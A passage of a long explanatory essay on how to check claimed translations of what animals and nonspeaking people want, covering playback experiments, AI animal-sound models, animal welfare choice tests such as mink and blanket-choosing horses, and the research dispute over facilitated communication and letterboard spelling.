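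Sayigh and colleagues write that they need larger samples to interpret these whistles correctly. In Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *One researcher, 15,000 whistles*, Sayigh says the playbacks have to cover dolphins of different ages and sexes, doing different activities. Sorting the recordings is also slow: one research assistant took five months to classify about 15,000 whistles by eye, while the team and colleagues in Denmark worked on software that could help.

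A playback can also produce no difference in response. Manna and Bhadra (2020), in *Free-ranging dogs do not distinguish between barks without context*, tested 157 street dogs in 40 groups in West Bengal. At least 30 days after recording a group, the experimenter hid a Bluetooth speaker about three metres from the group's centre. She played the group's own barks and those of two other groups, in random order, in three rounds. The dogs were about as likely to respond to the other groups' barks as to their own group's, and they responded about as quickly, for about as long and in similar numbers.

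The title claims more than this result supports. A dog may recognise its companions' barks but see no reason to respond. The experimenter also chose the longest and clearest recordings regardless of why the dogs were barking, so some barks may have been hostile and others playful. Manna and Bhadra point out that street dogs do react to other groups' barks in real territorial disputes. Their explanation is that dogs need context to understand a bark. If so, a translator that receives only the sound is missing part of the message.

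For many calls, nobody would expect a visible response. Chimpanzees have a soft "hoo" that seems to mean "stay put", and a chimpanzee that obeys it does nothing. Other calls take a long time to have an effect. A bonobo whose call to another party indicates that it wants to join them may set off up to 15 minutes later. Different calls can also get the same response. Salis and colleagues mention a 1971 experiment with crows that tested five call types. The researchers predicted that the birds would move towards the loudspeaker for four of them. Even if all the predictions came true, the experiment could not show which of the four meanings belonged to which call.

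### What the sound models output

Several research groups now train large AI models on animal sounds, but the output is very unlike the messages on a pet owner's phone. The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that develops AI for studying animal communication, has built NatureLM-audio, which takes a recording and a question in English and answers in English. It can, for example, name the species or the type of call, or briefly describe the sounds. It learned from recordings that people had labelled, so its answers resemble a biologist's field notes, such as "begging call of a chick". Translating that call as "I want that worm" would go beyond the label, as PettiChat's "I want those treats" goes beyond a bark.

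DolphinGemma, which Google announced in 2025, takes in a stretch of dolphin sound and predicts which sounds are likely to come next, much as a language model predicts words. It outputs no English, and a model can get good at this kind of prediction without any information about what the sounds are for. The Wild Dolphin Project, Google's partner, also has an underwater system that plays artificial whistles for things dolphins like, such as seagrass, in the hope that the dolphins will copy the whistles to ask for those things. That might be a good way to find out what a dolphin wants, but it would fail the first Doctor Dolittle criterion because the dolphins would be learning a new signal.

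Project CETI has analysed thousands of codas, the short patterns of clicks that sperm whales exchange, and found that they combine a small number of rhythms, tempos and other features. From this, researchers can tell which differences between codas might matter, but not what any of them means. The project has also built a model that generates artificial codas. Yovel, whose group did something similar with bats, regards imitation as the easy part, since a model can produce convincing calls just by learning the statistics of real ones.

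None of these systems turns calls into sentences that the animals have confirmed. Euronews' *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (November 2026) calls the translation of animal language "a distant prospect", and Greenwood's *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* (November 2026) notes that two-way conversation has not happened yet. Katie Zacarian of the Earth Species Project told Nautilus that the project's technology is an "assistive tool", like a microscope, and that she doesn't expect it to become a Rosetta Stone for every species.

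### Dogs that press word buttons

Some dog owners avoid translation by giving the dog floor buttons that play recorded English words, such as "outside", when the dog steps on them. This method also fails the first Dolittle criterion, but it has the advantage that the owner can open the door and see whether the dog goes out.

The idea is older than the buttons. *Talking Dogs* describes Rolf, an Airedale terrier who became famous in Germany after Clever Hans did, for tapping out grammatically correct messages in an alphabet code. In the early 1960s, Elizabeth Mann Borgese taught her setter Arli to type on a modified typewriter. As with Hans, the dogs could have picked up the answers from their owners' posture or gaze.

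In 2024, the cognitive scientist Amalia Bastos and colleagues tested 59 pet dogs that already had buttons that play words. To separate the effect of the words from that of the owners' cues, they had either the owner or a stranger say a word or press its button. The dogs behaved appropriately after words for play and for going outside, regardless of who presented them or how. The owner's tone of voice can't explain this result, since a button sounds the same no matter who presses it. The researchers did not find the same result for food words.

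This shows that dogs can understand some of the words, but not that their own presses express what they want. The same group also analysed 21 months of presses by 152 dogs. Some pairs of buttons came up more often than they would by chance, and the dogs did not just copy their owners' presses. But the analysis can't rule out other cues from owners, such as a glance at the lead before a dog presses "outside", and it can't show what the dog wanted at that moment.

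A message-passing test could get closer. One person would hide a dog's toy behind a gate or empty its water bowl, then leave. The owner would come in without knowing which had happened, and a camera would record the presses. If the dogs pressed "toy" or "water" to match what they had seen, their owners could not have told them which to press.

### Harms, hype and the caller's side

Playing calls to animals can harm them. Animals that flee from a recorded alarm call lose time for feeding or resting, and if they often hear false alarms, they may stop reacting to real ones. Some experiments get their evidence by alarming the animal. In one that Salis and colleagues describe, researchers waited 90 minutes after a chimpanzee had been in a fight, then played it an aggressive bark from a close ally of its opponent. The chimpanzees paid great attention and often moved away, but they largely ignored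 barks from animals with no such bond. This is good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of alliances. César Rodríguez-Garavito of New York University, quoted in *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?*, warns that people could also use AI to lure or manipulate animals for entertainment or exploitation.

Playback may also create the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An elephant that hears a relative but finds only a speaker is in a situation that never arises naturally, and it may keep calling because nobody is there. A good control can answer part of this objection. Pardo and colleagues played both rumbles through a speaker, so the strangeness of the situation can't explain why the elephants responded more to one than to the other. But the strangeness could still make both responses unlike anything elephants normally do.

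Some methods are gentler. The finches could end any sequence with a peck, and a few captive birds provided tens of thousands of answers without anyone frightening a wild flock. Researchers can also do without playback and record what happens around each call, such as who approaches, who leaves and whether there is food. They have worked out the likely meanings of many chimpanzee and bonobo calls and combinations this way, but observation alone has the same limit here as with whales that always feed together. The Coller Dolittle Prize requires non-invasive methods, a term researchers interpret broadly. Sayigh's team uses it for recordings made with suction-cup microphones, including some made while dolphins are briefly captured for health checks.

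Other critics accept the experiments but object to how people talk about them. Stephanie King thinks that words like "decode" encourage premature claims by scientists. Luke Rendell, who studies marine mammals at the University of St Andrews, says that some organisations now treat decoding as a matter of "when", not "if", and that similar overreach damaged the field's credibility in the past. Jeremy Coller, for example, said when he announced the 2026 prize that he had "absolute conviction we'll crack the code by 2030". Joyce Poole, who worked on the elephant study, calls the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and would be content to understand them.

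Elie still thinks that two-way communication is achievable if researchers start with species like the zebra finch and work up to harder ones. But she told Scientific American that machine learning is not enough without information about what the animals are doing. King accepts that AI can transform research when people use it responsibly, so the two are close on method. On the evidence so far, Rendell is right about the word. After more than a decade of work on a bird with 11 call types, the finch experiment supports categories such as "contact call", which are still far from sentences.

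Even a perfect playback result can mislead us about what an animal wants. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, sometimes gives an alarm call when no predator is nearby. Other animals run for cover, and the drongo takes the food they leave behind. If a system translated the call as "Danger!", the listeners would confirm it every time by fleeing, even though the drongo wanted their food.

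## The view that wants show in costly choices, not in calls

Nobody could tell from a drongo's alarm call that the bird wants another animal's food, but anyone who saw it take the food could infer this. Animal welfare scientists have relied on this kind of evidence since the 1970s. They let an animal choose between options, then make its favourite harder to get. This method requires no translation, so the animal's choices can serve as ground truth for checking translations.

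Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, did much to establish the approach. In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), she argued that how much an animal will do or give up to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about that situation.

Signals alone can mislead. *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021), also by Dawkins, describes cows whose eyes cool both when people confine them to trim their feet and when they get especially tasty food. "Stress" hormones rise in animals trying to escape, but also in animals that have just got food or a mate. A system that read either signal as distress would sometimes report the opposite of what the animal wants.

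### Free choice

The simplest test is to offer two options and see where the animal goes. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen, and they showed no preference. She suggested that the hens may not have seen enough difference between the two, since both were indoors. When the alternative to the cage was an outside run, hens clearly preferred the run, though those from battery cages first had to get used to it.

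Choices can also show how hens rank the features of a cage. The hens in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978) preferred a large cage to a small one and a grass floor to wire. When they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, they chose the grass.

Psychologists use free choice with infants too, for instance by letting them reach for one of two puppets. But a free choice gives only a ranking. A hen may step onto grass because she badly wants it, or because it is slightly nicer and she gives up nothing to get it.

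### What an animal will pay

Researchers measure how strongly an animal wants something by making it work to get it, for example by pushing a heavier door or pressing a lever more times. Dairy cows learn to switch on rotating brushes that groom them, and they push open very heavy gates to reach them. Dawkins (2023) reports in *Farm animal welfare* that they also choose the brushes over trees. The cows seem to want the touch, and will stand still to get it, though someone who saw a cow rubbing against a tree might have translated this as "I want to rub against a tree".

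A demand curve plots how much an animal takes at each price. Suppose a mink can visit a pool or a compartment with toys, and the researchers change the weight of the doors:

| Door weight | Weekly visits to the pool | Weekly visits to the toys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 kg | 90 | 50 |
| 1 kg | 81 | 25 |

With light doors, the two seem equally attractive. The difference appears as the price rises, and elasticity measures it:

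elasticity = change in log(visits) / change in log(price)

From the lightest door to the heaviest, the elasticity of demand is log(25/100) / log(1/0.25) = −1 for the toys and log(81/100) / log(1/0.25) ≈ −0.15 for the pool. A 1% increase in weight therefore reduces visits to the toys by about 1% and visits to the pool by only about 0.15%. Demand for the pool is inelastic, so the mink keeps going there even though it has to work harder. Total effort (weight times visits) stays at 25 for the toys but rises from 25 to 81 for the pool.

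Dawkins argued in 1990 that withholding something for which demand is inelastic is very likely to make an animal suffer, so zoos, farms and laboratories should provide those things first. Demand theory became the most common approach in this research, according to the review *Operant animal welfare*, although researchers disagree about which version is valid.

### The mink that paid to swim

Fur farmers kept mink in wire cages about 90 cm long and argued that the animals' good health and breeding showed they had adapted. Critics thought the mink were frustrated because they couldn't patrol long territories, hunt and swim as wild mink do. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used the mink's own choices as evidence.

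Eight male and eight female mink were housed separately, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six compartments contained either a pool, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or objects replaced every day, such as packaging and traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much effort the mink would make for space alone. The doors were loaded with weights from 0 to 1.25 kg, and each weight stayed in place for a week. The mink lived in this set-up around the clock, so one that didn't open the weighted door to swim couldn't get a swim later without that effort.

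Mason and colleagues calculated elasticity and total effort, as in the example above. They also recorded the most effort each animal made for a single visit, and estimated the consumer surplus, which is roughly how much more effort the animal would have made than it had to. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

The researchers then blocked access to one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not increase without the second nest or the empty compartment. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, calls the responses to losing food and losing the pool indistinguishable. That claim is doubtful, because the reported difference (t = 2.47) would normally be significant with 14 animals.

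Cortisol is also one of the ambiguous signals that Dawkins warns about, and it rose most in the mink that became most active when they lost the pool. Cortisol is better evidence when combined with the mink's choices. The mink had already shown that they valued the pool far more than the empty compartment, and only losing the pool raised their cortisol.

*Using economic techniques*, an account of four years of mink research with doors of up to about 2 kg, reports that the measures mostly agreed, but that elasticity depended on how much effort a resource took to begin with. If swimming takes as much effort as pushing a 1 kg door, doubling the door weight from 0.25 to 0.5 kg raises the total effort only from the equivalent of 1.25 kg to 1.5 kg, or by 20%. Visits may then hardly fall even if the mink only mildly wants to swim. This is a good reason to use several measures.

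### Trading a reward for relief

Researchers can also test how much an animal wants something by making it unpleasant to reach. For example, they could put sugar water at the far end of a cold floor and lower the floor's temperature until a rat stops crossing. That temperature shows how much discomfort the rat will accept to get the sugar.

Painkillers allow the reverse test, in which an animal gives up a treat for relief. Rodents offered a sweet solution and one with a painkiller usually prefer the sweet one. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes experiments in which rodents with inflammation drank more of the opioid fentanyl than before. Rodents with nerve damage did not, and fentanyl relieves that kind of pain less well. If the rodents had simply liked the drug, both groups should have drunk more.

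In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury, Weeks and colleagues (2000) trained lame and healthy chickens from commercial flocks to tell two feeds apart by colour, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, then offered them both. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet. The drug also helped lame birds walk better.

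This seems to show pain without words, but later results are mixed. A 2011 study did not replicate the choice of drugged feed, according to *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016). In that paper's own tests, lame birds injected with carprofen stood longer in shallow water before sitting down, but did not cross an obstacle more often. Carprofen also reduces inflammation, so it might help a bird to move without easing any pain. Hothersall and colleagues therefore tried an opioid, which does not reduce inflammation. It did not make the birds stand longer, and it seemed to make them drowsy.

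A chicken in pain may ignore the drugged feed, because it has to learn that eating feed of one colour makes its leg feel better some time later. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, made the connection easier to learn. They injected hens with either a painkiller or salt water, and each time put them in a place with a particular colour and position, so the hens could come to prefer the place where they had felt better. They used 35 hens with broken keel bones and 12 without, and concluded that the drug put hens with fractures in a positive state.

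### Horses that ask for a blanket

In 2016, Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues in Norway came closest to getting a verified report of what a nonverbal being wants. They taught 23 horses to touch one of three symbols with their muzzles, meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change".

*Researchers Try to Answer the Question To Blanket or Not to Blanket* (Nadeau, 2022) describes how trainers taught horses to use blanket symbols. A horse first learned to touch a board for slices of carrot. The trainers then showed it a single symbol, and when the horse touched it, they immediately put the blanket on or took it off. Next the horse had to choose between two symbols, and if it wasn't wearing a blanket, it got carrot only for choosing "blanket on".

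The trainers then directly tested whether the horse's answers were faithful by changing its state. They put a thick blanket on it until it was hot and checked that it touched "blanket off". On another day they kept it outside without a blanket, in rain or chilly weather, until it tensed up and tucked in its tail, and checked that it touched "blanket on".

In the final tests, each horse got carrot whatever it chose. If it chose "no change", the trainers still acted out a blanket change, so it got the same attention. All 23 horses learned the task within 14 training days. EQUUS's *Training horses to choose their own blankets* reports that on one cold, rainy day, all 10 horses with blankets asked to keep them, and 10 of the 12 without blankets asked for one. The other two asked for a blanket on different days, one at −12 °C and one in sleet at 1 °C, MRCVSonline reports.

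Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, put the same horses through 355 tests. Above 20 °C, the horses always chose to go without a blanket. Below −10 °C, horses already wearing a blanket kept it in 80% of tests, and those without one asked for one in 90%. Sunshine also affected their choices. On a cloudy, windless day at −1 °C, all four horses tested kept their blankets, but on a sunny, windless day at −5 °C, four of six asked to have them removed.

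A trainer standing in the rain can also guess what a horse will want, so the horses might have followed the trainers' posture, as Hans did. But some horses called out and ran towards the trainers before their turn, then asked for their blankets to come off, and turned out to be sweaty underneath, according to a passage from the 2016 paper quoted by Boing Boing (2016). The trainers could not see the sweat, which makes cueing less likely, although on a mild day they might have guessed. A handler who didn't know which symbol was which would be a better safeguard.

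The symbols are human inventions, so they don't help anyone translate a whinny. The horses also didn't have to work for their choice, so it shows which option they preferred but not how strongly. To measure the strength of the preference, the researchers could put the "blanket on" board behind a heavy gate.

Norwegian and Swedish researchers are extending the method in the HorseVoice project, and students are training their own horses to use it. The plan for 2026 was to ask trained horses whether they want a blanket after exercise. Grete Jørgensen, who leads the Norwegian part, says in NIBIO's *New research project gives horses a voice* that there are in principle no limits to what one can ask a horse. She also asks what people should do if a horse chooses not to be ridden at all.

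### What choices leave out

An animal can choose only among the options it gets, so the one it prefers may still be bad. If Dawkins had stopped after comparing the battery cage with the pen, she might have concluded that hens don't mind cages. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering more options, and Dawkins suggests starting with what the species does in the wild.

Habit is harder to rule out. Mejdell and colleagues estimated the temperature at which a horse was equally likely to choose wearing a blanket or going without one in cloudy, dry, still weather. This was 6 °C for horses that arrived at the test wearing a blanket and −2 °C for those that arrived without one, so at 2 °C most horses in both groups would have chosen to stay as they were. The groups contained mostly different horses, and only the blanketed group included clipped ones, so differences in their coats may explain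 part of the gap. Testing each horse both with and without a blanket at the start would show how much of the gap is due to habit.

Novelty can have the opposite effect, drawing an animal to an option it will soon lose interest in. The mink study controlled for this well by requiring each level of effort for a week and putting new objects in one compartment every day. The mink still valued the pool more than that compartment. Habit can't explain the swimming either, because these mink had grown up in farm conditions and their ancestors had been captive for more than seventy generations.

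Animals may also want something and then not like it once they have it. To address this, Dawkins proposes using computers to record, over long periods, where animals spend their time and how hard they work, so that a first impulse counts for less. There are also mathematical limits on inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

Dawkins accepts that animals do not always choose what is healthy, so she defines good welfare as being in good health and having what one wants. A vet would check the animal's health separately, and a translator should be judged on whether it reports the want accurately. If an overweight dog's collar sends "I want those treats", the report may be accurate and the owner may still be right to refuse.

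The method mostly cannot test whether an animal wants a distant outcome. Horses learned what the symbols meant because the blanket went on or came off at once, and in some training sessions they then had half an hour to an hour to feel the difference. No horse can learn in this way that an injection today prevents an illness next year. No choice test can check a report such as "I want to see the vet", and health measures can show only whether the visit would help.

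### Scoring a machine against the choices

Dawkins's 2021 article sets out steps for developing software meant to recognise what animals want. Researchers first use choice tests to find out which situations the animals seek and avoid. They then record how the animals sound, look and move in both kinds of situation, and use only the signals that reliably differ. Chicks, for example, give loud, high calls when they are cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when they have what they want. Pigs' grunts also differ between rewarding and punishing situations, but they overlap so much that a single grunt is a poor guide. Dawkins expects machine learning to find differences that people miss.

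The horses would be good subjects for testing a machine's reports. A camera and microphone would record a horse in its paddock, and the machine would have to output "I want my blanket" or "I don't want my blanket" before anyone brought out the boards. A handler who had not seen the report would then let the horse choose, and the researchers would count how often the choice matched the report.

The system would also have to beat a guess based on temperature alone. Such a guess would usually be right below −10 °C or above 20 °C, but much less reliable near freezing, because individual horses differ. Among horses tested without a blanket, one asked for one in 87.5% of its tests and another in only 22.2%. A translator that used the horse's own signals should do better than a guess based on both the weather and the horse's past choices.

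Measuring how hard an animal will work for something could also test the wording of a translation. If a collar sends "I'm starving" on one day and "I could eat" on another, the animal should be willing to push a heavier door for food on the first day. If it will push only the same weight on both days, the difference in wording came from the language model. To test "those treats", one could put two kinds of treat behind equally heavy doors and see which the animal chooses.

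No published study seems to have scored a machine's sentences about an animal's wants against the animal's own costly choices. *AI for One Welfare* (2025) notes that current welfare assessments lack validated indicators of animals' feelings. Dawkins works on OPTICFLOCK, one of the most developed automated systems, which uses cameras to watch the movement of whole chicken flocks. According to Oxford's 2025 article *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, it monitors mortality, walking ability, leg health and infection, so it covers mainly the health half of her definition of welfare.

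*AI for One Welfare* also shows that a simple test can reveal a model's errors when the right answers are known. In it, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged from photographs whether parts of cows were clean or dirty. With the best image preparation, the model identified every dirty hind leg, but it was right only 71% of the time overall because it also labelled more than half of the clean ones dirty. On udders it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Experts had labelled the photographs, so the researchers could see that the model leaned towards "dirty". To get such labels for a cow's wants, somebody would first have to run the choice tests.

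## The dispute over testing who writes a nonspeaking person's messages

Offering people choices can't reveal everything they want. Someone who doesn't speak still needs words to tell a doctor where it hurts, complain about a school or report that a carer has hit them. Nearly 30% of autistic people have little or no speech. Some of them spell out messages with a helper's support, and for more than thirty years researchers have argued about whether the words are the nonspeaking person's or the helper's.

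In facilitated communication, a helper supports a nonspeaking person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. The method became very popular in the 1990s. Its supporters believe many nonspeaking people can read and write but need help controlling their movements.

In two newer methods, the helper usually doesn't touch the person. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, the helper, often a parent, holds up a letterboard or tablet and uses words or gestures to encourage the person to spell. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed one, the rapid prompting method, while teaching her autistic son Tito, who later learned to write and type on his own. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with her, founded the other, Spelling to Communicate, which has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

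Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes a session in Texas in June 2026. Ally Betchan, 22, pointed to letters that spelled "Donna knows" and seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped under the board or leaned towards a letter, and Betchan eventually spelled "caring hurts". An onlooker can't tell whether the taps helped her concentrate or guided her to the letters.

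### How a helper can steer without knowing it

People unknowingly make small movements towards what they expect. Psychologists call these ideomotor responses. Suppose a helper is supporting someone's wrist and expects the word "ball". She may resist slightly when the hand drifts away from B and relax when it gets close, and it will feel to her as if the hand went there by itself. If she is holding a letterboard, she may tilt or shift it instead. She can also shape a message by deciding when a word is finished, or by treating an unexpected letter as a mistake.

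Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller accept that helpers can steer what a person spells. Mukhopadhyay often sees parents do it out of enthusiasm, but she doesn't question their belief that the words are their children's.

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested how much helpers influence the typing. They asked children in Finland to type their own names on a paper keyboard while helpers, whose eyes were closed, supported their hands. No child's name came out right. The researchers then secretly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the others went on tapping the blank surface as the helpers guided their hands.

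### The message-passing test

In 1993, Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson, Raymond Paglieri and Allen Schwartz published one of the first American message-passing tests, which hide the right answer from the helper. They ran the test at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff used facilitated communication with 25 autistic people and expected the results to support the method.

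The researchers chose the 12 people who seemed to communicate best and 9 helpers who firmly believed in the method. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, reports that nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or had long conversations with support. The post also reports that the pictures showed everyday objects and that the participants got to know the room beforehand, worked in short sessions and took breaks when they seemed agitated.

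A screen between the two allowed the researchers to show each of them a different picture. The participants also tried to type without physical support, and could not name the pictures that way. The trials with support came in three forms:

| What the helper saw | Answer if the person is the author | Answer if the helper is the author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | Right | Wrong, or a lucky guess | No clear right answers |
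| The same picture | Right | Right | Right answers |
| A different picture | The person's picture | The helper's picture | The only pictures named were the helper's |

Judges found no clear correct answer to the participant's picture in 180 trials. This count presumably excludes trials in which both members of a pair saw the same picture, since Saloviita and colleagues report that the pairs did name those pictures.

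The trials with different pictures are the most informative because anxiety, tiredness or trouble finding a word can explain a wrong answer or no answer, but not why someone types the name of a picture that only the helper has seen. Some supporters now attribute such matches to telepathy, and the popular podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* claims that some autistic spellers are telepathic. Unconscious steering by the helper explains the matches without telepathy, and it also explains why the answers were wrong when the helper saw nothing.

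According to the original abstract, reproduced in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, the helpers were "unknowingly determining what was typed". The 1993 documentary *Prisoners of Silence* shows that the results devastated them. Another abstract on the same page describes a study of 21 people who received 20 hours of training. Some helpers noticed new abilities during the training, but none of the 21 showed unexpected literacy when the helpers couldn't see or hear the questions.

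### A test designed around the objections

Supporters answered that screens and strangers make a test unnatural and cause anxiety. Saloviita and colleagues tried to avoid these problems. They tested all 11 children who regularly used facilitated communication in one Finnish city, so nobody could object that they had picked the wrong cases. The school speech therapist, who already knew the children, ran the tests, mostly in her usual therapy room. She used no screen and stopped if a child or helper seemed uncomfortable. She also accepted misspellings and similar words, because supporters had suggested that autistic people may have trouble finding an exact word.

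When the helper knew the answer, 81 of 100 responses were right, compared with 3 of 190 that were right or partly right when the helper didn't. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because a toy car, a doll, a ball and a watch were used in both conditions. With these objects, the children got 83% right when the helper could see the object and nearly every answer wrong when the helper couldn't.

In one direct test of the helper's influence, the therapist showed each child a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage and gave the helper only the word "sleeps". Four messages included that word, but no message contained "rabbit" or "cage". One message, "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", seems to expand on the helper's cue rather than describe the picture.

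Support even made some children less able to express themselves. One girl could type short phrases on her own. Looking at a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, she typed "Teddy eats honey" in Finnish without help, but "ollo illoillo oppi" when a helper supported her hand.

### What the reviews found

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for an international society of communication specialists, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (2018), Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues searched for later experiments on authorship and found none. Three new studies had analysed messages without first checking who wrote them. Saloviita and colleagues had already noticed that older studies counted against facilitated communication when they controlled what the facilitator knew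 and supported it when they did not.

These results are about facilitated communication. For the letterboard methods, *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) found 5,856 publications, none of which contained an adequate authorship test. The reviewers want practitioners to stop using these methods until such tests show that the methods work.

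The large number makes the review sound more informative than it is. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) points out that the reviewers excluded almost all the publications after reading only the abstracts, and read 25 in full. The reviewers had also predicted that they would find few or no suitable studies. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia and the father of a letterboard user, objects that they left out other standard methods, such as eye-tracking. He compares this to asking whether six-month-olds know that hidden objects still exist, but accepting only recent studies in which the infants reach for the objects.

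Jaswal is right that a review with no eligible studies leaves open whether letterboard users write their own messages. But the reviewers' narrow criterion suits the question of authorship, because a study can describe a person's gaze, vocabulary or typing errors in detail without separating what the person knows from what the helper knows.

In 2018, researchers were about to publish a blinded test of a letterboard method with a mother and her minimally verbal son, but the mother withdrew her consent because she believed that people could identify her. According to The Transmitter, the abstract reports no evidence of authentic communication. A test of one pair can't establish whether the method works for thousands of users, but no published blinded test has found evidence that it does.

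### Where letterboard users look

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) provides the best evidence for letterboard users. Nine nonspeaking autistic people aged 14 to 26 wore glasses that recorded where they looked. All had used a letterboard for more than two years. An assistant they knew read them a short text, asked 24 questions and held up the board without touching them.

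The participants pointed to about one letter per second, and on average 94% of the letters were correct for the words they were spelling. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second earlier. In 1,000 simulations for each participant, random looking fell on the next correct letter less often. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

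Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing could hardly produce this. The assistant would have to indicate one of 26 letters, and the participant would have to notice the cue, interpret it and act on it, then repeat this for the next letter. Each participant had at least one run of more than 20 correct letters. Clever Hans, by comparison, needed only one cue, to stop tapping.

Participants also resembled fluent typists in two other ways. They paused longer before the first letter of a word than within words, as if planning the next word. They were faster with common letter pairs, such as "nt", than with rare ones, such as "tn", even though the distance on the board is the same.

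These results count against one simple version of the critics' view, in which the assistant slides the board under a passive finger. They also distinguish this group from the Finnish children, none of whom kept a steady gaze on the keyboard during facilitation. Critics also have not shown exactly how a letterboard helper would convey whole sentences. In *What's wrong with thinking that FC works for some people?*, a critic recalls seeing Sue Rubin, the subject of a documentary, type on a keyboard that someone held up. The critic suspected that the other person was choosing the letters, but couldn't see the board move enough to explain how.

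### Why gaze and timing don't settle authorship

The assistant in the eye-tracking study had read the text aloud herself, so she knew everything the participants had been told. More than half of the questions asked for a word she had just said or for a fact from the text. She sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it. Jaswal and colleagues compare this to the way speaking people finish each other's sentences, but a speaking person can easily object if the guess is wrong.

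The calculation with 26 letters also assumes that every letter needs its own cue. Picking one of 26 equally likely letters takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. A participant who knows how to spell "sunflower" needs far less, because after "sunfl" there is hardly any choice left. If the assistant influences only how a word begins, the participant could finish it quickly, looking at each letter before selecting it. The participant would then be spelling a word that the assistant chose. We would expect a pause at the start of each word in this case too.

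Jaswal's own later experiment makes this more plausible. In *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, 31 nonspeaking autistic people played a game in which they tapped letters as they lit up on a screen. Before some rounds, the experimenter told them which sentence the letters would spell, for example "I should water the backyard today". Someone who can spell should be faster in those rounds, because they can predict the next letter. Sixteen of the 31 were faster with real sentences than with meaningless sequences.

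This is good evidence that some nonspeaking people can spell, which many experts had doubted. The game took over 550 taps, so some of the other 15 may have known how to spell but gotten tired or lost concentration. Jaswal says the study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication.

But it bears on the eye-tracking study, because the players also paused between words and were faster with common pairs of letters, even though the experimenter had chosen every sentence. The two patterns therefore indicate that a person can spell, but not that the person chose what to spell.

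An earlier eye-tracking study by Saloviita and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It describes a man whose gaze and pointing were related more often than chance would predict while a helper supported his hand, but who failed message-passing tests. The study is weaker evidence than Jaswal and colleagues' because, as they point out, its recording was noisy.

The 2020 study would have been much stronger if someone else had read the text and asked the questions while the assistant was out of the room or had music playing in her headphones. She would then have held the board as usual. If the participants had still answered correctly, she could not have been the source of the answers.

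### The case against message-passing tests

Jaswal and colleagues avoid that kind of test for several reasons. Children who talk get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know, while nonspeaking children get very little. Letterboard lessons usually cover material the helper knows. An unfamiliar setting and high anxiety, which is common in autism, could make the test even harder. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* also warns that researchers once judged African American children to be linguistically deprived on the basis of unsuitable tests. The same children did well when the linguist William Labov tested them in other ways.

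An unsuitable test can make people look less able than they are. But if the problem is lack of practice, a family could play the test as a game, with one parent hiding something and the other holding the board, for months before anyone records the results.

A nervous person would not need a perfect score to show that they are the one answering. If they have to identify which of four pictures they saw, and the helper doesn't know, the chance of getting at least 6 out of 10 right by guessing is only about 2%. Spelling an object's name correctly by luck, with no options to choose from, would be even less likely.

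If letterboard users struggle to tell helpers things the helpers don't know, as this explanation claims, then their most important messages are the least reliable. A helper may not know about a user's hidden pain, dislike of a medicine or abuse by a carer.

### Finding the people for whom it works

David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks the debate has become too polarised. He believes some autistic people may benefit from these methods, especially those who go on to type independently, and wants researchers to identify them in several ways. He calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" if a study includes enough people to show that the method works for some and not for others.

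Testing each person individually is better than arguing about all nonspeaking people at once. An average can hide one person who passes, and that person should not lose a way to communicate because others failed. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, is already running blinded tests of assisted spelling. She is also recording electrical activity in nonspeaking people's brains to look for signs that they understand speech.

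Independent typing would avoid the problem of the helper, but it seems rare. Mukhopadhyay told The New York Times that only about 15 of the thousands of people she has taught went on to write or type on their own. The two sides also disagree about which independent typers ever used facilitated communication. *ASHA 2025*, a critic's account of a conference, denies that Jordyn Zimmerman, a well-known independent typer, ever did.

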